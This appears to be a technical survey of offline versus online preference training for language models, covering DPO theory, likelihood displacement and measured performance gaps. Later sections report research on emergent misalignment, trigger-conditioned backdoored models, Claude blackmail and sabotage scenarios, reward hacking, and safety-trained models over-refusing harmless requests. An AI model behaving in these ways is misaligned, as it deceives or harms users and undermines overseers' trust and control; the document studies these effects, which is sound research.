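$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[r^* - \hat r\big]$$

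Coverage limits how much these errors matter. If a policy gives each response at most $C$ times as often as the reference model does, an error on any response counts at most $C$ times as much under that policy as it did in the accuracy assumption.

Online training needs this limit only for policies near the reference model, because a bounded reward model keeps the trained policy there. By Lemma 4.1, if $\hat r$ lies between $-R'$ and $R'$ for every response, then

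$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{online}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The KL divergence equals the policy's average of $\hat r/\beta$ minus the average of $\log Z(x)$. The first quantity is at most $R'/\beta$, and the second is at least $-R'/\beta$. Theorem 4.2 then replaces the global constant with the local constant at that distance:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{2R'/\beta} \sqrt{\delta}\big)$$

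The local constant never exceeds the global one, so the bound for online training is never worse. How much better it is depends on $\beta$ and on the reference model. In the version of the example where the reference model gives $y_3$ one time in a million, the global constant is a million. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the local constant is still about 180,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which is loose enough to allow a policy that always gives $y_3$, so the two constants are equal. The theorems show the clearest difference between the methods when the reference model gives some responses a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do.

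The exact optimum of online training is better behaved than the local constant suggests, because the limit on rewards also caps its probability ratio for every response, however rare. With $R' = 1$, the cap is about 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ but about 490 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

### The bounded-reward assumption

Much of the online advantage in these theorems comes from the limit on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this limit, online training fails on the same counterexample, since a reward model that gives $y_3$ an unlimited score would pull the policy towards it. They defend the limit by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during online training, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit and becomes infinite when the policy gives a response that the reference model never gives.

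An example in the paper's appendix shows how much limiting the learned reward's range matters when the reference model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference model gives one response probability $1/n^4$, and the learned reward is too high by $n$ for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error is only $1/n^2$. With $n = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and equal true rewards, the resulting policy produces this one-in-10,000 response about 69% of the time. If the learned reward had to stay between −1 and 1, the share would be below 0.1%.

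The assumption therefore favours online training, but it reflects a real difference between common implementations. It also means the theorems do not rule out an offline method with a better safeguard, such as a limit on the implied reward or a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

### No new judgments and no search for better responses

In Song and colleagues' analysis, neither DPO nor online training against a reward model receives new human judgments. The proved advantage of online training is that it penalises the model's own samples when they are improbable under the reference model.

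The result is therefore not about discovering better responses. Suppose $y_3$ in the example were in fact the best of the three. Online training would still give it probability zero, as the reference model does. The benchmark policy $\pi^*$ never gives $y_3$ either, so the guarantee counts this omission as no loss at all. DPO might give $y_3$ some probability, but no comparison would have told it to. (When responses share features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a good response missing from the data, as Song and colleagues show in another example.)

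Some later accounts explain this theorem less precisely. In their 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi say it holds because online methods can explore high-reward regions that the data did not cover. They also define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone, whereas Song and colleagues assume local coverage, which requires the data to cover many more policies. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal policy is not enough for online training with a KL penalty, because a small KL divergence does not rule out large probability ratios. Earlier work obtained a guarantee under this weaker condition by adding explicit pessimism, but its algorithm is not computationally practical for language models.

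Kim and colleagues describe the result more accurately when they say that DPO needs global coverage to turn a small loss on the reference model's responses into a performance guarantee. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the broader claim that online methods can discover new problem-solving strategies. That may be true when a verifier grades new attempts, but it does not follow from Song and colleagues' theorems.

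Stronger guarantees are possible if training can fit rewards accurately on the current policy's own samples. *REBEL* (2024) introduced an online algorithm that samples two responses, obtains their rewards and trains the policy so that the change in the responses' relative log probability matches the difference in their rewards. Its theorem requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained policy is compared with. But the theorem takes the reward function as given and assumes an accurate fit on the current policy's responses. If the reward comes from a model fitted to old comparisons, the theorem guarantees a high score from that model, but people may still judge the policy's responses to be poor.

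### HyPO, a test of the diagnosis

If DPO's weakness is that nothing penalises its drift outside the data, adding the missing penalty should help even without new labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. It also samples responses from the current model and adds a penalty for their KL divergence from the reference model:

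$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

HyPO needs no labels or reward model scores for the new samples. In theory, a version of HyPO that keeps the KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$ has the same guarantee under local coverage as online training.

The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human preferences between summaries. The win rate measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the human one. With the open model Pythia 2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.39% to 50.50% and cut the KL divergence from 68.95 to 48.98. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.17% to 46.44% and the KL divergence fell from 44.90 to 27.07. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over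 the data instead of one. Because of the extra sampling, HyPO took four to five hours to train instead of one to two.

HyPO also beat DPO on general conversation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% to DPO's 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This result is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because HyPO also had a penalty on response length in that experiment and DPO did not.

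HyPO did not close the gap with PPO. Song and colleagues refer to the PPO results in *REBEL*, which used a similar set-up. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) examined the effect of the KL penalty on the same task more closely. Like HyPO, its method PMLE (preference maximum likelihood estimation) combines a loss on recorded pairs with a KL penalty on online samples, but its preference term leaves out the reference model. The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B.

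| Source | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Song and colleagues | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |
| *REBEL* | DPO | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| *REBEL* | PPO | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | DPO | 47.3% | 64.35 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | PMLE | 49.1% | 31.42 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | PPO | 72.0% | 24.94 |

Win rates from different papers are not directly comparable. The DPO run in *REBEL* scored higher than Song and colleagues' HyPO run, so differences in set-up matter as much as the penalty did. Comparisons within each paper are more informative. In *Beyond RLHF*, the online penalty halved DPO's drift but raised the win rate by less than two points, while PPO was almost 25 points ahead of DPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, PMLE and PPO had nearly the same final KL divergence (24.20 and 24.38) but win rates of 59.0% and 82.0%.

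Uncontrolled drift is therefore a weakness of DPO, and a penalty on unlabelled samples reduces it. But on this task, drift explains only a small part of the gap in quality. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implied reward, a possibility their theorems do not address.

(A different method has since taken the same abbreviation. The HyPO in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) stands for Hybrid-DPO and modifies the DPO loss for pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response.)

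### When the policy cannot express the true reward

Global coverage is sufficient in Theorem 4.1 only because the theorem also assumes that DPO's implied reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. Gopalan and colleagues studied the misspecified case, in which no available policy implies the true reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every possible set of probabilities or imply every possible reward function.

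In their example, the responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Initially $\theta = 0$, so each response has a probability of one third and global coverage holds with a constant of 3. But the policy cannot make $a_1$ more likely relative to $a_3$ without making $a_2$ less likely relative to $a_3$.

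Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. The reward of $a_1$ is higher by 1, so it wins 73% of them. DPO matches this preference by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response. With $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ ends close to 1 and the probabilities of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The policy's average reward is then about 1.85, which is worse than the reference model's 2.

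The result depends on which pairs annotators compared. More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation of the loss. If most comparisons were between $a_1$ and $a_2$, DPO would lower $\theta$ and make the best response more likely. Online training with an accurate reward model would also lower $\theta$, because it optimises the average reward of the policy's own responses without requiring the policy to reproduce every reward difference. This advantage requires a reward model that can express rewards the policy cannot, and enough comparisons to fit it.

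Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem's accuracy assumption fails here. The policy class does not fit the reward, and good coverage cannot make up for that. No value of $\theta$ brings the mean squared error of the implied reward below 0.5, even after the best constant shift. With a coverage constant of 3, an error that large makes the bound greater than 2, which is larger than any possible difference in reward between two policies in the example.

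Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset to its implied reward. The offsets account for reward differences that the policy cannot express, and a penalty discourages offsets that would change which policy is best. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. AuxDPO trains only on recorded pairs, so at least some of DPO's shortcomings can be fixed without collecting new responses.

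## How offline training can produce behaviour absent from its data

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, training on comparisons between two responses lowered the probability of a third, because one parameter controlled all of them. A language model's responses also share parameters, so training on a fixed dataset can make the model behave in ways that are absent from the dataset. Much of the value of training depends on this generalisation, since nobody could record a good answer to every prompt. But offline training collects no judgments of the new behaviour, so it cannot detect when the model has generalised badly.

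### An unseen response that training makes more likely

The three responses from Song and colleagues' example of feature-level coverage show how this happens. Their features are $(1, 0)$ for $y_1$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $y_2$ and $(0, 1)$ for $y_3$. The policy weights the features and gives each response a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \exp\big(w_1 \phi_1(y) + w_2 \phi_2(y)\big)$$

The weights start out equal, so each response has a probability of one third. Annotators compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and they prefer $y_2$ in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means the reward of $y_2$ is 0.5 higher than that of $y_1$.

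With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is smallest when $\log \pi(y_2) - \log \pi(y_1) = 0.5$. This difference equals $(w_2 - w_1)/2$, so training makes the weight $w_2$ larger than $w_1$ by 1. The same change puts $\log \pi(y_3)$ above $\log \pi(y_2)$ by 0.5, so the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are in the ratio $1 : e^{0.5} : e$.

| Response | Role in the data | Probability before | Probability after |
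|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | Compared, usually loses | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| $y_2$ | Compared, usually wins | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| $y_3$ | Never compared | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The preferred response becomes less likely, and the unseen one takes half of the probability. A stronger preference makes this worse for $y_2$. If it won 95% of its comparisons, its probability would fall to about 0.05 and that of $y_3$ would rise to 0.95. (Song and colleagues print rewards that make $y_1$ the best response, which contradicts their conclusion that $y_3$ rises. The conclusion holds with the preference reversed, as here.)

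The DPO loss has only one solution here, unlike in the earlier example of leaked probability, where the loss did not determine how likely the uncompared response became. The shared features determine the probability of $y_3$. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, $y_3$ is the best response, and DPO has found it even though it does not appear in the data.

Now suppose $y_3$ is harmful and the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and −5. The comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same as before, so training produces the same policy. The average true reward falls from −1.5 to about −2.4, whereas the best policy would produce $y_3$ only 0.25% of the time. Online training against a reward model with the same two features would make the same mistake, because that model would also score $y_3$ highest. The KL penalty would not prevent this, since the new policy's divergence from the old one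 is only 0.08. New comparisons that included $y_3$ would reveal the problem.

Song and colleagues simulated both outcomes. They gave 100 responses 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, leaving out the best response. DPO and online training both made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely on average. In a second simulation, they treated 500 responses as unrelated and compared only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about those responses' rewards.

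*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in real text. After a single gradient step on one pair of responses, the preferred response and its paraphrases became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the two recorded responses, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response goes from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.01, the model now favours the preferred response ten to one, but a probability of 0.29 has moved to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as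 the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced the catastrophic kind with one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

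A model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with a vector that summarises the text so far. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers, training raises other tokens according to how well their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the two coordinates of a vector stand for negation and emphasis, with "No" at $(1, 0)$, "Never" at $(1.2, 1)$ and "Yes" at $(-1, 0)$. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is $(-0.2, -1)$. The negation they share has cancelled, and what remains points slightly towards "Yes". These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues often found that the difference between the two tokens' vectors had a large component unrelated to the preferred token.

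For longer responses, they measured similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal summary vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of a general preference dataset, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred responses' probability. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more likely, as expected from DPO. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

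In their main experiment, they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and an automated judge marked which were refusals. The preference labels favoured refusals over non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both responses were of the same type. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

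For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the dataset did not compare refusing with complying for those prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and some of that probability went to compliance. The model had written all the responses just before training, so sampling from the reference model did not prevent the failure.

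Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a complementary account that does not depend on similar pairs. They proved that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For each such response, the penalty is proportional to

$$t \log t, \qquad t = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

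This is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. In an ordinary KL divergence, the responses that gain probability would add to the penalty, but here they add nothing. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data, every optimal policy for this objective cuts the recorded responses to 37% of their reference probability or less. This result describes optimal policies, and an actual training run may stop well short of one.

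### Attempts to fix displacement

Razin and colleagues' remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates above their starting level, and raised them more than adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response did. Filtering discards most of the data, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the similar pairs. They make small random changes to the model and favour those that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

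Other methods alter the loss. Pipano and colleagues replaced $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest when the probability has not changed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the starting model. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass over the data to 34.7% after four, while their method stayed at about 51%, which means its summaries were hardly any better than before training. Preferred responses still became less likely under their method, though by less than under DPO.

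Attempted fixes can lower quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.37%. Adding an SFT term reduced it to 4.25%, and Cal-DPO, which is designed to keep the preferred response's implied reward from falling, scored 4.56%.

Even when the probability of preferred responses stays steady, training can make a model worse at other tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, with an SFT term added to DPO. The preferred responses kept roughly their original probability, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points at sorting queries into five categories but hardly changed at extracting facts from filings. The preference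 data included neither task. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment does not identify what caused the drop.

Safety training with DPO often has its intended effect. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied it to models from eight open families, using a public safety dataset, and the models became much more resistant to harmful requests. They also refused more harmless requests that contained alarming words, and their answers became less helpful. The paper's own method, which penalises both recorded responses for moving away from their reference probabilities, was nearly as safe as DPO and led to fewer needless refusals. Such a penalty limits the total probability that moves to other responses, but not how it is distributed among them.

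### Narrow data that cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on prompts very different from those in the dataset. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. None of the examples concerned politics or personal advice, yet the resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The training was supervised and used a fixed dataset, with no preference comparisons and no reward to exploit.

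A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to *人工知能* (2026), Nature Asia's Japanese summary of that article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

The insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment, which did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so testing without it would have missed the misalignment.

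Later work found the effect with other models and training data, but not in every model tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it. With medical training data, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. But the training loss does not show the problem, so a developer must know what to test for.

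The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training and used it to partly predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. There is still no agreed explanation of why the effect is so broad, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark published in November.

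### Good behaviour can spread too

Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic have deliberately used broad generalisation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which the company's Claude models, using software tools autonomously, could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They traced the misbehaviour mainly to a gap in coverage. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats without tools, and in unfamiliar situations the model seemed to revert to patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

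Researchers first tried to fill the gap by training on similar scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant always behaved well reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

A very different dataset worked with far less text. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own, answers carefully. Three million tokens of this advice brought the rate close to zero, about as low as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test did. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the rate was 19%.

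Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large enough set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Identical data can also have different effects depending on a model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. The examples in a dataset are therefore not enough to predict its effect, even when they all show good behaviour.

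Alignment training does not always generalise this well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios that resembled their test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it.

### Familiar patterns and long solutions

In all these experiments, the model already had most of the abilities involved, and training changed when it used them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already complied with about a quarter of the unsafe requests before DPO raised that share to two thirds. GPT-4o could already write a villain's speech, and Claude could already explain why blackmail is wrong. A model can apply such abilities in new situations or combine them in new ways without exploring during training.

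Finding a long solution, such as a new proof or a complex program, can be a different kind of problem. Suppose it takes 30 correct decisions, each between two options that look equally good to the model. An attempt would succeed about once in a billion tries. If offline training on other problems raised the chance of each correct decision to 60%, an attempt would still succeed only about once in 4.5 million tries. At 95%, it would succeed 21% of the time, so the problem would require little search.

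If existing skills do not favour the right options that strongly, the model needs information about which ones work. An offline dataset can supply it if someone has already found and recorded the solution, as in distillation from a stronger model. Otherwise, the information has to come from trying options and checking the results. Checking each decision would find the solution in at most 30 checks, whereas grading only the final answer would mark every attempt wrong until one happened to succeed.

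## The measured gap between offline and online training, and its causes

Most direct comparisons favour online training, including those in which both methods learn from the same human preferences. In those comparisons, online training has no extra information about what people want, so its advantage needs another explanation. Several research groups have looked for one by changing some parts of the training process and keeping others fixed.

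### Quality at equal distance from the starting model

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave both sides the same loss. They used IPO, which minimises

$$\left[\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\right]^2$$

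For a single pair, this loss is smallest when the two log ratios differ by $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at the experiments' usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$. The offline runs took their pairs from a fixed dataset. The online runs sampled both responses from the current policy and used a preference model, which compares two responses directly, to choose the winner.

Tang and colleagues used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They relabelled four public datasets with it: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, and Chat Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The policies and the preference model that graded the online samples each had 770 million parameters. That grader learned only from the relabelled pairs, so online and offline training had the same information about preferences. They measured quality by how often the golden model preferred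 a policy's responses to those of a strong fixed policy, and plotted this win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model.

With both offline and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Online training did better even though Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training and only one fixed configuration for online training. Increasing the policy size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

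### The same data in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training performs better because its data cover more responses. They saved every pair of responses an online run had produced, with the grader's labels. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, because it made the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, offline training on most tasks did little better than it had on the original offline dataset. The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled data brought offline training close to the online result.

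The shuffled dataset covers the policies of the online run well. Its responses are drawn from an equal mixture of the policies at the run's 4,000 steps, so none of those policies is more than 4,000 times as likely to produce a given response as the mixture is. Poor coverage in the shuffled dataset therefore cannot be the only cause of the gap.

However, good coverage of the online run's policies does not ensure good coverage of the policy being trained offline. In online training, each batch comes from the current policy, so the ratio of policy probability to data probability is 1 at every step. Once those batches are shuffled for offline training, an early batch may contain responses that the starting model would rarely give, and a late batch may contain responses that the model no longer gives. The offline policy also changes differently from the online one, and the pool may lack the responses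 it becomes likely to give. If training makes a bad response more likely and no pair contains it, nothing directly lowers its probability again, whereas an online run would soon sample and grade it.

The shuffling test does not rule out this explanation, and a further result supports it. Performance fell only when the order became much more random, so data from a slightly older policy seem to be nearly as good as data from the current one.

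The gap also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Offline training on the shuffled data then roughly matched online training, so coverage of the pool explained the gap much better. This is probably because imitation directly raises the probability of the recorded winner, whereas IPO, like DPO, can lower the probability of both responses. In the IPO experiments, the winning responses in the original dataset became less likely under every form of training, and their probability fell most in offline training.

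### Better responses are not always better data

To test whether mediocre data was holding offline training back, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final policy of an online run and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the policy that generated the data.

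For example, suppose the starting model gives a mediocre response A 98% of the time and two excellent responses, B and C, 1% of the time each. If the dataset compares only B with C, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy can then minimise the loss by dividing 2% between B and C in the right ratio while still giving A 98% of the time. The dataset covers the best responses but doesn't compare either of them with A, so it contains no evidence that they are better than A.

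Results on other datasets also fit this account. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from step 800 of the online run worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The original dataset, whose responses the starting model had been trained to imitate, was also hard to beat. Making the two responses in a pair more different did not help by itself.

A developer can also bring the model closer to the data. Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a public dataset of safety preferences, and the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new responses, labeled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. PPO was about as safe, at 99.5%, and its answers were much more helpful.

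Some offline pipelines therefore collect the model's own responses before training begins. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes mixing such responses with existing data as a way to avoid using a judge throughout training. *OffSeeker* (2026) used the same approach for a research agent. The model attempted each task several times, and *OffSeeker* paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

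### Why a reward model might help without new information

Swamy and colleagues approached the gap from their theorem that online and offline training should reach the same policy. In the simplest case, $\beta = 1$ and a bonus for randomness replaces the KL penalty. The best policy for a reward $r$ then gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. Every policy $\pi$ also defines a reward, $\log \pi$, for which $\pi$ itself is the best policy. Suppose the reward model can express these rewards and no others. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that best fits the comparisons, the best-fitting reward is $\log \hat\pi$, and optimising against it returns $\hat\pi$.

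This result holds regardless of data coverage. It does not conflict with Song and colleagues' theorems, in which online training has the advantage because the reward model's scores are bounded and DPO's implied reward is not.

Swamy and colleagues' experiment with summaries did not match this prediction. Online DPO, which trained on the model's own summaries as ranked by a reward model, beat offline DPO. The policies were Pythia models, and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one added layer. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already completed offline DPO, with no new human data.

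They then tested several explanations:

- **Weak regularisation.** Both sides used the same penalty for leaving the reference model, and the gap remained. As HyPO had already shown, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples improves DPO but leaves it behind PPO.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples can make a solution easier to compute even when they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
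- **Better use of varied data.** Reward models might gain more than policies from comparisons between many different models' responses. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human data with pairs sampled only from the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round still improved the model that had finished offline DPO.
- **Better generalisation.** The reward model did rank new responses more accurately than DPO's implied reward. It was also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset, so unfamiliar responses cannot be the whole explanation.

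In the third test, offline DPO trained on pairs from the starting model roughly matched an online round that began from the same model. Part of the online advantage in the main experiment may therefore have come from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models'. The match is not conclusive, because GPT-4o both labelled the offline pairs and judged the results.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good grader is often simpler than a good generator, and that networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. In their maze example, grading a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Online training first finds a simple reward and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline training has to search among all policies.

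DPO's implied reward does not avoid the difficulty, because it is a sum of scores for individual tokens. For the best policy, the score of a token $a$ after the text $s$ is, up to a constant that depends only on $s$,

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

The score depends on the reward of every way the response could continue. A separate reward model only has to score the finished text.

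### Testing the difference between grading and generating

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when grading is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes generation much easier. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about one point. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference text. Applying this metric requires knowing the reference text, which a model could then simply copy. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

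One study found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that grading summaries is fairly simple.

These results support the hypothesis, but some of them are also consistent with other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset of the same size covers a much larger share of them, and a coverage explanation would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that had not learned the reference texts would have provided little useful signal for training the policy.

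Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of the reasoning more directly. They proved that a policy's implied reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, \exp(\delta/\beta)$$

For $\delta/\beta = 2$, the right-hand side is about 7.4 times the reference probability. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy could grade answers perfectly and still solve the problem fewer than eight times in a billion.

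One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After DPO training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's implied reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the same Pythia model generated no valid routes. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn to grade answers without learning to generate them, at least on this task.

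Razin and colleagues give another reason implied rewards are often less accurate. A separate reward model scores the network's internal summary of a response, so two responses with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. The implied reward depends more on the exact tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. In experiments with six models, separate reward models did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

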